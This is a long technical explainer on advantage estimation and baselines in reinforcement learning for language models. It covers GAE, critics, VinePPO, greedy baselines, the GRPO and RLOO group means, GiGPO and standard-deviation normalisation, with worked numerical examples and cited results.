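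| Step | Prediction before | Prediction or reward after | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.9 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.416 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.24 | 0.3 |
| Third | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The update makes the second step less likely at $\lambda = 0$ because the critic's prediction fell, but more likely at the higher settings because the answer still succeeded. Either update could be right, since the step may have been a mistake that the third step corrected, or the critic may have underestimated its value.

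In their experiments with simulated robots, Schulman and colleagues usually got the best results with $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 0.99. In a long written answer, however, $\lambda = 0.95$ gives a final reward a weight of only 0.6% for a token 100 places earlier, and practically none for a token 1,000 places earlier. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) set $\lambda$ to 0.999888, which leaves the first token of an 8,192-token answer with about 40% of the final signal. This clearly beat $\lambda = 1$ on a set of reasoning puzzles. They point out that earlier comparisons, such as the one between 0.95 and 1 for DeepSeek-R1, could easily have missed such a narrow range.

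### Which errors in a critic matter

The temporal-difference error uses the critic's predictions for the states before and after the action. A mistake in either prediction can flip the sign of an advantage, but only a mistake in the prediction for the later state changes the expected update.

Suppose that at the second step of the answer above, the policy chooses equally often between two continuations. The first leads to success 80% of the time and the second 60% of the time, so the true value before the choice is 0.7. With $\lambda = 0$, these are the estimates:

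| Critic | First continuation | Second continuation | Expected update favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.1 | −0.1 | First |
| Predicts 0.9 before the choice | −0.1 | −0.3 | First, by the same amount |
| Predicts 0.4 after the first continuation | −0.3 | −0.1 | Second |

In the middle row, the update pushes down the probability of the better continuation whenever the policy samples it, but it pushes the worse one down harder. The error shifts both estimates equally, so it is an ordinary baseline error and only adds variance. In the last row, the error depends on which continuation the policy chose, and training makes the worse continuation more probable on average. More samples only make this wrong result more certain.

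More generally, bootstrapping with an inexact critic does not bias the expected update if the critic is wrong by the same amount after every possible action. At $\lambda = 1$ the prediction after the action drops out, so GAE leaves the expected update unbiased however bad the critic is. Lower settings reduce noise but can introduce bias. Schulman and colleagues regard bias as worse than noise because it can make training settle on a solution that is not even a local optimum. They found that $\lambda = 0$ performed poorly in their tasks.

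If the algorithm trains the critic on a batch before computing that batch's advantages, the critic's predictions will depend on the actions the policy has just sampled, and a baseline must not depend on those actions. In the extreme case, the critic could memorise the returns, so that every temporal-difference error is zero and the policy learns nothing. Schulman and colleagues avoid this by computing the advantages with the critic from before the update.

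### How well critics fit

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) measured how well critics worked on simulated walking robots. The critics predicted their training targets accurately, even on new data, but on one robot their predictions were off by about 50% from the policy's actual returns. The targets were the critic's own earlier predictions plus GAE advantages, so a critic could match them while both drifted away from the true returns.

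Ilyas and colleagues also fitted a near-exact value function to 5 million samples from the current policy, and it reduced the variance of gradient estimates far more than the ordinary critic did. With the usual 2,000 samples per update, the critic looked only slightly better than no baseline. But agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward, so even a small reduction in variance can greatly increase reward over a whole run.

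Kazemnejad and colleagues carried out a similar check on a language model, DeepSeekMath 7B, as it learned to solve competition mathematics problems. To estimate the true value of a partial solution, they had the policy complete it 256 times and took the share of correct answers. PPO's critic often gave high values to partial solutions that almost never led to a correct answer, and low values to promising ones. The researchers also sampled five possible next steps from the same point. For most of training, the critic gave its highest value to the best step little more often than it would have by chance.

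The same critics had an *explained variance* of 0.7 to 0.9, meaning that their predictions accounted for most of the variation in returns. This normally counts as a good fit, but much of the variation comes from some problems being easier than others, so a critic can score well by predicting how easy each problem is. Ranking five continuations of one solution requires predicting differences within a problem. Bootstrapping depends on the same differences, so explained variance is a poor guide to whether a low $\lambda$ is safe.

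The critic's errors grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest this happens because early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorisation, while later steps are more varied.

### Rerunning from a partial answer

VinePPO, proposed by Kazemnejad and colleagues, estimates values from sampled completions instead of a critic. At each reasoning step, the policy completes the partial answer $K$ times (9 by default), and VinePPO averages the rewards. A step's advantage is the average after the step minus the average before it, and every token in the step gets this advantage. VinePPO uses the completions only to estimate values, not to train the policy directly.

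These estimates are noisy. If the true chance of success is 0.5, nine completions give a standard error of about 0.17, which is larger than the effect of most steps because most barely change the chance of success. But the errors average to zero whichever action is taken, whereas a critic may consistently underrate a particular continuation. The expected update is therefore correct for any number of completions $K$, even though VinePPO uses an estimate after the action as well as before it.

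VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than both PPO and methods that give every token in an answer the same advantage, on two sets of mathematics problems and with two models. Each VinePPO update took up to twice as long as a PPO update for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for the 1.1-billion-parameter one. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy sooner, in about two thirds of the time for the larger model and a third for the smaller. VinePPO and PPO differed only in how they estimated values, so the gain is good evidence that critic error was limiting PPO's accuracy on these tasks.

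Many later methods also assign credit to parts of an answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 56 credit-assignment methods for language models from January 2024 to July 2026 and sets out what a rerun must hold fixed. The survey treats a critic's output as a proxy until someone has checked it against reruns.

Zhang also warns that feeding text back to a model is not the same as resuming the original computation, since the model's cached internal state and random sampler may differ, which can add noise to the estimates. The problem is larger when the model uses tools, because a faithful rerun must then restore both the conversation and anything the model changed outside it, such as a database.

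### Critics with information the policy lacks

A remedy that takes less compute is to make the critic's predictions easier by giving it information that the policy does not receive, such as the correct answer or other attempts at the same prompt. Venkatraman and colleagues do this and call the result a *privileged value function*. The expected update stays unbiased as long as this information is independent of the next token, given everything the policy has received so far. A reference solution written in advance meets this condition, as do separate attempts and their rewards, but the rest of the answer being scored and its reward do not.

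They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on three kinds of task, always with $\lambda = 1$, so that the critic could affect learning only through variance. The privileged critic did best in every comparison. On Reasoning Gym puzzles, even ordinary critics beat a baseline equal to the mean reward of a group of answers. When the task was to predict a program's input or output, the ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group mean, but a critic that saw three other attempts did better than the group mean. The gain was largest on Sudoku, where the policy filled in one cell per turn and the critic saw the completed grid. Without the grid, a critic must solve much of the puzzle to tell whether a move was right.

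The extra information changes the comparison in some tasks but not in others. If the prompt determines the correct answer, as in Sudoku, the exact value function is the same with or without the extra information. The policy does not see the solved grid, so its future moves have the same probabilities either way, and the grid only helps an imperfect critic estimate a value that the visible position already determines. Other attempts at the prompt also leave the exact value function unchanged, because they do not influence how the current attempt continues. The comparison does change when a hidden fact affects the reward and cannot be inferred from what the policy sees, such as which of two faults a broken machine has. A critic that receives this fact predicts how well the policy usually does *with that fault*, so the comparison holds the fault fixed.

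Venkatraman and colleagues also tested a mixture called TETHER for critics that start out inaccurate. Its baseline is $(1-\rho)$ times the mean reward of the other answers to the prompt plus $\rho$ times the critic's prediction. The weight $\rho$ starts at 0 and moves towards the value that would have best predicted the rewards in earlier batches. It isn't fitted on the current batch because that would let an answer's own reward affect its baseline. The mixture beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks, although it still did worse than the group mean on Sudoku.

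These results come from small models and two or three training runs per setting, and the comparison with the group mean does not account for the extra computation that a critic needs. It is also unclear how much of the trouble with ordinary critics comes from too little training. The critics here trained for only 20 steps before the policy started to learn, and Venkatraman and colleagues cite several studies in which training the critic for longer beforehand helped considerably.

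### The greedy baseline

A policy's usual behaviour can also mean its single most likely answer. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret et al., 2016) generates one caption by random sampling and another by *greedy decoding*, which picks the most probable word at every step. The greedy caption's reward is the baseline, so the method needs no critic, only one extra caption per image.

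In the three-answer example, the most likely (greedy) answer at the start is B, so the baseline is 0.7 and the advantages of A, B and C are 0.3, 0 and −0.7. B's probability therefore changes only when the policy samples A or C. The expected update is still (0.09, 0.075, −0.165), because the baseline does not depend on which answer is sampled. The variance is about 0.091, compared with 0.074 when the value function is the baseline.

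This standard moves in jumps. It stays at 0.7 while B is the favourite and leaps to 1 when A overtakes it. From then on the advantages are 0, −0.3 and −1, so no sample can earn a push upward, and A gains probability only when the policy samples B or C. (For longer answers, the word-by-word greedy choice is not always the most probable answer overall, which makes the standard a little harder to describe.)

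Rennie and colleagues chose greedy decoding because their system used it after training. They argue that comparing samples with the greedy caption forces training to improve greedy performance, but their own proof that the baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged counts against this. On average, training still raises the reward of *sampled* captions, and greedy captions improve only to the extent that they improve along with the sampled ones. Evidently they did, since the method scored 106.3 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human-written captions, while an earlier method based on REINFORCE scored 104.9. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (2020) later reduced the gradient variance further by changing the baseline.

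A second version completes the caption greedily from each partial caption, so every word gets its own baseline. This is similar to VinePPO's reruns, but uses one greedy completion instead of nine random ones. Rennie and colleagues found no significant further gain from it.

*ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applied the greedy baseline to language models trained on human preferences. Dropping the critic cut memory use by about 46% compared with PPO for a 7-billion-parameter model and made training about 1.6 times as fast, with results that matched or exceeded PPO's. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) explains that ReMax uses the greedy answer's reward as the baseline for every token, so it does not distinguish good steps from bad ones within an answer.

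The greedy baseline is even cruder when answers are scored only as right or wrong, because it can then only be 0 or 1. If the greedy answer is correct, correct samples contribute nothing and each wrong one gets an advantage of −1. If the greedy answer is wrong, only correct samples contribute. A policy that solves a problem 60% of the time may therefore learn only from its failures or only from its successes, depending on that one greedy answer. The value function would be 0.6 in either case, so every sample would contribute.

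## The group mean: comparing an answer with other answers to the same prompt

A single greedy answer is a crude standard when rewards can only be 0 or 1. Averaging the rewards of several randomly sampled answers gives a finer one, and it still needs no critic. GRPO and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) both work this way. For each prompt:

1. The policy samples $K$ answers independently.
2. A checking program or a reward model scores them, giving rewards $R_1, \dots, R_K$.
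3. The algorithm subtracts a baseline from each reward. GRPO uses the mean of all $K$ rewards, and RLOO uses the mean of the other $K-1$.
4. The algorithm multiplies the gradient of each answer's log-probability by that answer's advantage and averages over the group.

The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can change the objective. Some later variants omit this step, as do the formulas below.

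Suppose the policy gives four answers and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0.

| Answer | Reward | RLOO baseline | RLOO advantage | GRPO baseline | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Each wrong one | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Every GRPO advantage is three quarters of the RLOO advantage. To see why, write $b_i$ for the mean of the other rewards and $\bar R$ for the mean of them all. Since $\bar R = \frac{1}{K}R_i + \frac{K-1}{K}b_i$,

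$$R_i - \bar R = \frac{K-1}{K}\,(R_i - b_i).$$

GRPO's baseline breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the sampled action, because a high reward raises the mean it is compared with. This only shrinks the update. RLOO's expected update is the true gradient, since the other answers are independent of the one being scored. With $K$ answers per prompt, GRPO's expected update is $(K-1)/K$ times that gradient. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out that the learning rate can absorb this constant. That works only if every prompt gets the same number of answers. If some prompts get 2 answers and others get 16, those with 2 contribute 1/2 of their true gradient, while those with 16 contribute 15/16.

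The update also has a form that makes the comparison explicit. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that RLOO's update is an average over all pairs of answers in the group, where each pair contributes

$$\tfrac12\,(g_i - g_j)(R_i - R_j)$$

and $g_i$ is the gradient of answer $i$'s log-probability. In the three-answer example, where A, B and C earn 1, 0.7 and 0, a group consisting of A and C changes the logits by (0.5, 0, −0.5). B's logit stays put. A lone sample of C scored against the value function raised B more than A, simply because B was more probable. A group avoids this because its advantages sum to zero, which cancels every change to the logits of answers outside it. (A real language model shares its parameters among all answers, so the separation is never this clean.)

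In terms of the four questions about alternatives, the group mean replaces the whole answer with another whole answer from the same policy. Only the prompt is held fixed, and nothing happens afterwards because the answer ends the episode. On average this is the same comparison as with the value function at the prompt, but in any one group the alternatives are the few answers sampled. If the policy solves a problem 25% of the time, the RLOO baseline for a correct answer in a group of four is 0 in 42% of groups, 1/3 in another 42% and 2/3 in 14%. In the remaining groups, under 2%, the baseline is 1 and the correct answer gets no credit.

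### Equal credit for every token

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) prove in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* that every token in an answer gets the same advantage when the only reward comes at the end. If a correct answer contains a mistake that a later line corrects, the update reinforces the mistake as strongly as the correction.

Over many samples, training still makes the wrong step less likely. Suppose the policy opens its solution with a wrong step half of the time. It then succeeds 20% of the time after the wrong step and 60% of the time after the right one, so the value function is 0.4. In a large group, the wrong step gets an advantage of 0.6 in one run out of five and −0.4 in the other four, for an average of −0.2, which is exactly its strict advantage. One in five runs with the wrong step reinforces it, so training needs enough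 samples for the other four to outweigh that one.

Mishra and colleagues also measured how much the answers' contributions to the gradient vary. They trained Nemotron-4B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with groups of 2, 4 and 8. For every group size, the contributions within a group lay mostly along about two directions in parameter space. That is the maximum for a group of 2, but groups of 4 and 8 could have spanned up to three and seven. Mishra and colleagues suspect that answers to the same prompt have similar gradients because they share much of their wording and structure. The model still learned faster with larger groups.

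### Later turns and the value at the start

The same method extends to tasks with several turns by treating the whole interaction as one answer. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) compares complete conversations in groups of four to train a dialogue model to ask for clarification when a user's reference is ambiguous. A useful question and a redundant question in the same conversation get the same advantage.

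The group mean is also the wrong baseline for judging a late turn, because it estimates the value at the start of the run. Mishra and colleagues derive the size of the mismatch. Here $r_1, \dots, r_H$ are the rewards, $s_h$ is the situation at turn $h$, $a_h$ is the action taken there, and the group is assumed to be large.

1. GRPO gives turn $h$ the weight $\sum_{j=1}^{H} r_j - V(s_1)$.
2. Given the run so far and the action $a_h$, this weight averages $\sum_{j<h} r_j + Q(s_h,a_h) - V(s_1)$.
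3. The strict advantage is $Q(s_h,a_h) - V(s_h)$.
4. The average weight therefore exceeds the strict advantage by

$$\sum_{j<h} r_j + V(s_h) - V(s_1).$$

If the only reward comes at the end, the excess is $V(s_h) - V(s_1)$, which is how much better or worse off the run already was at step $h$ than at the start. In the following example, the first turn leaves the agent in a good or a bad position equally often. The agent succeeds 80% of the time from the good position and 20% from the bad one, so the value at the start is 0.5. The second turn offers a better and a worse move, and the policy picks each half the time.

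| Position | Second move | Chance of success after it | Strict advantage | Average weight under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Better | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Good | Worse | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Bad | Better | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Bad | Worse | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

The update usually reinforces a mistake made from the good position and discourages the right move from the bad one. In these cases the weight has the wrong sign as a measure of the individual turn, and more samples of the same turn will not correct it.

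The expected update is still right, because only the difference between the two moves' weights affects the average. In each position the better move's weight exceeds the worse move's by 0.2, as their strict advantages do. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Group Policy Gradient*, state the general rule that a baseline may be any function of the history before the action. The excess in step 4 is such a function. *SocialRL* (2026) reaches a compatible result for a multi-turn version of GRPO, whose update approaches the policy-gradient direction as the group grows, with an error of order $1/K$.

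So Mishra and colleagues' term for the excess, "bias", is correct for the credit given to a turn but misleading as a description of the average update. Their statement that the excess grows linearly with the turn number is also too strong, because its two parts tend to offset each other. For example, an agent that is certain to earn 1 on each of ten turns has earned 5 before turn six and has 5 still to come, against 10 expected at the start, so the excess is zero. Averaged over all runs, the excess is zero at every turn, though its spread from run to run can grow. The mismatch also occurs within a single written answer, where the chance of success changes from token to token but GRPO compares every token with the value at the prompt.

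This mismatch adds noise. In the example above, a sample of the second turn has 1.6 times the variance it would have if the baseline were the correct value for its position. *RTPO* (2026), which derives the same mismatch independently, argues that the problem is worse in practice because runs of one task often end up in very different situations. The differences between those situations can be as large as the turns' true advantages, or larger.

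The result about the expected update also depends on the usual conditions, including data from the current policy. GRPO normally clips its updates to limit how far they move a probability, and the clipping rule treats positive and negative advantages differently. Chen and colleagues show that clipping has no effect if the algorithm takes one step per batch. With several steps per batch, an advantage with the wrong sign can do more than add noise to the update.

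### Groups at shared states

One remedy is to compare each turn with other turns taken from the same point. VinePPO, discussed above, does something similar by running new completions from each partial answer, but this takes a lot of time and computation when every turn involves a website or a simulated house. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, an algorithm that avoids the extra runs. Several attempts at one task often pass through the same state, such as the same page of search results, so GiGPO compares the turns taken from that state.

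GiGPO samples a group of complete runs and computes an advantage for each, as GRPO does. It then searches the runs for repeated states, called anchor states. For each anchor state, it collects every action taken there and the discounted return that followed, then subtracts the mean of these returns from each one to get a local advantage. A turn's advantage is the sum of its run's advantage and its local advantage.

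Feng and colleagues illustrate this with an online shop. In one run, the agent opens the wrong item, returns to the results page and picks the right one. In another, it clicks through to the next page of results and fails. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for picking the right item, the returns from the results page might be 1 for the right item, 0.81 for the wrong item two steps earlier, and 0 for the next page. Their mean is about 0.60, so the local advantages are 0.40, 0.21 and −0.60. This order is sensible, but opening the wrong item is still reinforced because that run recovered. Without discounting, the right and wrong items would have the same advantage.

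The results are good. Feng and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. All the group methods used groups of 8, and each figure is the average success rate over three training runs. The GiGPO column gives results for the version that does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Model and task | PPO with a critic | RLOO | GRPO | GiGPO |
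|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, ALFWorld | 54.4% | 69.7% | 72.8% | 86.1% |
| 1.5B, WebShop | 51.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 67.4% |
| 7B, ALFWorld | 80.4% | 75.5% | 77.6% | 90.2% |
| 7B, WebShop | 68.7% | 65.7% | 66.1% | 75.2% |

Removing either of the two advantages made the results clearly worse. The grouping added about half a second to each six-minute training iteration.

It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from the better comparison. GiGPO's local advantage uses discounted returns, unlike GRPO's advantage, so GiGPO also favours shorter routes to success. The attempts in a group are also not always independent, because one run can visit the same state more than once. Early in ALFWorld training, more than a fifth of the groups contained ten or more actions from only eight runs, so some run must have returned to the same state. The return from its second visit then enters the baseline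 for its first. The first action helped determine whether there was a second visit, so the baseline depends on that action, which can shift the expected update.

GiGPO also needs states to recur. Over 65% did in ALFWorld, but if no two runs ever reach an identical state, GiGPO reduces to GRPO. Feng and colleagues suggest grouping similar states in such cases. Chen and colleagues studied the resulting trade-off by sorting states into bins and using each bin's mean return as the baseline. GRPO is the special case with a single bin. On a simulated lunar landing, learning suffered when bins were too coarse, because they mixed unlike situations, and when they were too fine, because they held too few samples for a reliable mean. *ProCredit* (2026) uses a coarse grouping and subtracts one mean from all turns of all attempts at a task, partly because a mean over only a few turns is so noisy.

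The number of runs matters for the same reason. With one bin per time step and 128 parallel runs, Chen and colleagues' method scored 257 on the lunar landing task, while PPO with its critic scored 201. With 4 runs, their method scored 74 and PPO scored 118.

### How close the group mean comes to the value function

For whole answers, the group mean is a noisy stand-in for the value function at the prompt, and Zhou and colleagues work out what the noise costs. They measure the mean squared error of the estimated gradient, which is the average squared distance from the true one. Their benchmark is an "oracle" algorithm that knows the exact value function. Averages over pairs belong to a class called U-statistics, and the standard theory of these splits the error of RLOO's update into two parts:

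$$\text{error} = \frac{\text{oracle's error with one answer}}{K} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{K^2}\right).$$

The first part is the oracle's error with $K$ answers. The second part comes from estimating the baseline, and it shrinks faster than the first as the group grows. In the three-answer example, the second part is exactly $1.75/(K-1)$ times the oracle's error.

| Group size | Extra error compared with the oracle |
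|---|---|
| 2 | 175% |
| 4 | 58% |
| 8 | 25% |
| 32 | 6% |
| 64 | 3% |

Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real model. They had three versions of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answer 500 arithmetic questions, with groups of 4 to 64 answers per question. The group baseline did better than no baseline at every group size. Its error was close to the oracle's with 8 answers and almost indistinguishable from it with 32 and 64. DeepSeek used groups of 64 to train DeepSeekMath, the model for which it introduced GRPO.

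Zhou and colleagues also claim that the group mean is asymptotically optimal, meaning that for large groups no other baseline that depends only on the prompt gives a smaller error. This claim needs the extra assumption that, for a given prompt, an answer's squared gradient size is uncorrelated with its reward. Without that assumption, the value function is not the least-variance baseline, so matching the value function is not optimal. They support the assumption by pointing to the success of methods that use the value function, but this is weak evidence because a baseline can work well without being the best. The result about matching the oracle does not need the assumption.

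If the total number of answers per update is fixed, larger groups mean fewer prompts, and differences between prompts then add noise. Zhou and colleagues derive a best group size that depends on the model and the data but not on the budget. Their tests are inconclusive. On GSM8K, a group size of 32 did best at every checkpoint except the first, but with five runs per setting, most differences were not statistically significant. On a harder set of problems, with one run per setting, the best size was 64 for two budgets and 128 for the largest.

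### Replacing the group mean with 0.5

If rewards are 0 or 1, an even simpler baseline is the constant 0.5. Each correct answer then pushes its own probability up and each wrong answer pushes its own down, whatever rewards the other answers received. The expected update points in the same direction as with the group mean, so any difference in results must come from noise, step size, or parts of the algorithm that the theory leaves out.

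In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) tried this in GRPO with groups of 8 answers to mathematics problems. Performance dropped significantly, training became less stable, and accuracy declined in the later stages. Noise would explain why the decline came late. On a problem that the policy solves 95% of the time, the average squared advantage is 0.25 with a baseline of 0.5 but 0.0475 with the value function as the baseline, and such problems become more common as training succeeds.

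Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*. They gave correct answers an advantage of 1 and wrong ones −1, which is the same as subtracting a fixed baseline of 0.5 from the reward and doubling the result. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K for 200 steps. With groups of 4, the fixed baseline reached 73.8% accuracy over seven runs and the group mean reached 28.4%. With groups of 8, the fixed baseline reached 85.8% over five runs and the group mean reached 81.7% over seven.

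Nie and colleagues attribute the gap to groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, because the group mean gives no update there. In one training run with groups of 4, 69% of groups were of this kind. But the factor of $(K-1)/K$ already accounts for these groups, so the remaining groups supply the full expected update, though with more noise. The two methods also differed in other ways. The group-mean version divided by the standard deviation, and Nie and colleagues calculate that its expected step was about 30% smaller on a problem with a 25% success rate.

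Much of the 45-point gap may also reflect how quickly each method taught the model to give answers in the form the main test accepted, since the untrained model could evidently solve most of the problems already. It scored 25.5% in the main test but 81.4% in a second test on 200 of the questions, which sampled answers at random and allowed up to 512 tokens. In the second test, the gap between the trained models was 8 points, with 93.2% for the fixed baseline and 85.3% for the group mean. On MATH-500, a harder set of problems, the fixed baseline did slightly worse than the group mean with groups of 8, at 29.3% against 32.3% over three runs.

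*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that constant baselines of 0 and 1 gave about the same accuracy on science questions as the group mean, whether training used 8 questions or 1,024. The policy learns only from correct answers with a baseline of 0 and only from wrong answers with a baseline of 1. Williams's theorem predicts that even these extremes should behave alike once a batch is large enough to average out the noise.

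## When scoring within a group changes the objective

Subtracting a group mean doesn't change the direction of the expected update as long as the algorithm does nothing else to the rewards and each answer's reward depends on that answer alone. Language-model training often breaks one of these conditions. The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Some training systems throw out groups whose answers all earned the same reward and sample new ones. Others give a bonus for variety, which makes one answer's reward depend on the rest of the group. Each of these changes can make training maximise something other than the average reward.

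### Dividing by the standard deviation

Suppose a checking program gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer a reward of 0, and let $p$ be the policy's success rate on a prompt. The rewards then have mean $p$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A very large group's mean and standard deviation are close to these values, so an answer with reward $R$ gets the advantage $(R-p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. We can derive the expected update in three steps, writing $g$ for the gradient of the answer's log-probability.

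1. Subtracting $p$ changes nothing on average, so $\mathbb{E}[(R-p)\,g] = \nabla_\theta p$.
2. The divisor is the same for every answer to the prompt, so the expected update is $\nabla_\theta p / \sqrt{p(1-p)}$.
3. The derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ with respect to $p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the expected update equals $\nabla_\theta\,(2\arcsin\sqrt{p})$.

Davis and Recht (2025) point out in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that GRPO maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over the prompts, where $p$ is the success rate on a prompt, instead of the average success rate.

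This would make no difference with only one prompt, because the arcsine rises whenever $p$ does. But a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change that helps with one may hurt another, and the rescaling affects which trade-offs raise the objective. The factor $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is 2 for a prompt with a 50% success rate and about 4.6 for one with a 5% success rate. GRPO would thus favour a change that gains one percentage point on the 5% prompt and loses two on the 50% prompt, even though the average success rate falls.

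In small groups the effect is weaker. Davis and Recht also derive the exact objective for a finite group. Hold the other $K-1$ answers fixed and suppose that $s$ of them are right. The remaining answer gets one advantage if it is right and a lower one if it is wrong. Only the gap between the two affects the expected update, which is $\nabla_\theta p$ times the average gap. For RLOO the gap is always 1, so the objective is $p$ itself. For GRPO it is

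$$\sqrt{\frac{K-1-s}{s+1}} + \sqrt{\frac{s}{K-s}}.$$

In groups of two or three answers, the standard deviation is the same for every group of the same size that has both right and wrong answers, so the gap is the same for every $s$ and dividing by the standard deviation only rescales the update. The table shows how much more a percentage point counts on a prompt the model solves 5% of the time than on one it solves 50% of the time.

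| Group size | Relative weight of the 5% prompt |
|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.06 |
| 8 | 1.33 |
| 16 | 1.69 |
| Very large | 2.29 |

### Large advantages but small updates

Two claims in the literature about very hard and very easy prompts are both correct, though they seem to conflict. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, dividing by the standard deviation gives these prompts extra weight. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) observe in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* that the gradient vanishes as the success rate approaches 1.

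In a group of 16 answers with only one right, the mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.242, so the right answer gets an advantage of 3.87 and each wrong answer gets −0.26. In an evenly split group, each right answer gets 1 and each wrong answer gets −1. The lone right answer therefore gets almost four times the advantage of a right answer in the split group, even if it was a lucky guess. The eight right answers in the split group still have a larger total advantage, 8.

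*Three Operations on One Number* gives the general formula. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ are the average gradients of its right and wrong answers, then GRPO's update is exactly

$$\sigma\,(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-).$$

Without the division, the update scales with $\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma$. If the difference between right and wrong gradients is equally large in the two groups of 16, the group with one right answer produces an update 23% as large as the evenly split group's without the division, and 48% as large with it.

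The same holds on average over many large groups. In the table, "total push" means the size of the expected update when a single logit controls the success rate.

| Success rate | Weight per unit of success rate, with division | Total push without division | Total push with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The first claim is about the weight on the gradient of $p$, and the second is about the weight multiplied by that gradient. At both extremes of $p$, the gradient shrinks towards zero faster than the weight grows, so the product still vanishes.

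*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* estimates the effect of dividing by the standard deviation using Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with success rates for Llama-3.1-8B. In very large groups, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% would supply 13.9% of the total push without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with 6,000 prompts, one parameter per prompt, and groups of 8, the shares were closer, at 14.3% and 17.0%. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter of the prompts had reached a mean success rate of 0.88 without the division and 0.99 with it. Some of that difference may come from larger updates, since the standard deviation of right-or-wrong rewards is at most 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles every update.

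Davis and Recht say they don't know whether the arcsine is a good choice, and they see no general reason to prefer any rescaling to the plain success rate. They show that other methods amount to other rescalings. For example, averaging the gradients of only the right answers approximately maximises $\log p$, and dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation gives something close to the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A sufficiently flexible model would maximise all of these at once by always answering correctly. Most models can't solve every prompt, though, so the rescaling can affect their final result as well as how fast they learn. Davis and Recht concede that these practical effects are hard to predict, and they compare the choice to that between hinge loss and log loss in classification, where the better one depends on the task.

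Dividing by the standard deviation also causes trouble when the reward includes a penalty. Training often uses a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model. If the algorithm only subtracts a baseline, the penalty can be part of the reward. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, show that this no longer works once the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. Suppose both answers in a group of two are right, with penalties of 0.01 and 0.02. Their rewards are 0.99 and 0.98, the standard deviation is 0.005, and the advantages are 1 and −1, as large as those of a right and a wrong answer. Penalties ten times smaller would give the same advantages, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to the divisor. Yao and colleagues therefore compute the advantages from the checker's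 rewards alone and apply the penalty afterwards.

### Groups in which every answer scores the same

A group whose answers are all right or all wrong gives no update. For a prompt with success rate $p$ and groups of $K$ answers, the probability of such a uniform group is $p^K + (1-p)^K$, which is 43% when the success rate is 10% and the group size is 8. On the Big-Math problems, 44% of groups of 8 and 17% of groups of 64 would be uniform. The share usually grows during training, as the model learns to solve more of the prompts on every attempt.

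Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, argue that uniform groups distort the comparison in the groups that remain. On a hard prompt, most of the uniform groups are all wrong, so leaving them out raises the average of the group means. Among the mixed groups, which contain both right and wrong answers, this average is

$$\frac{p - p^K}{1 - (1-p)^K - p^K}.$$

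When a prompt's true success rate is $p = 0.1$ and each group has $K = 8$ answers, groups containing both right and wrong answers have an average success rate of about 0.176. In these groups, a right answer gets an average advantage of 0.79, where the exact value function would give 0.9, and a wrong answer gets −0.17, where it would give −0.1. On easy prompts, the group average is too low instead, so wrong answers get too small a penalty. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model can learn too little from hard prompts and exploit easy ones too much.

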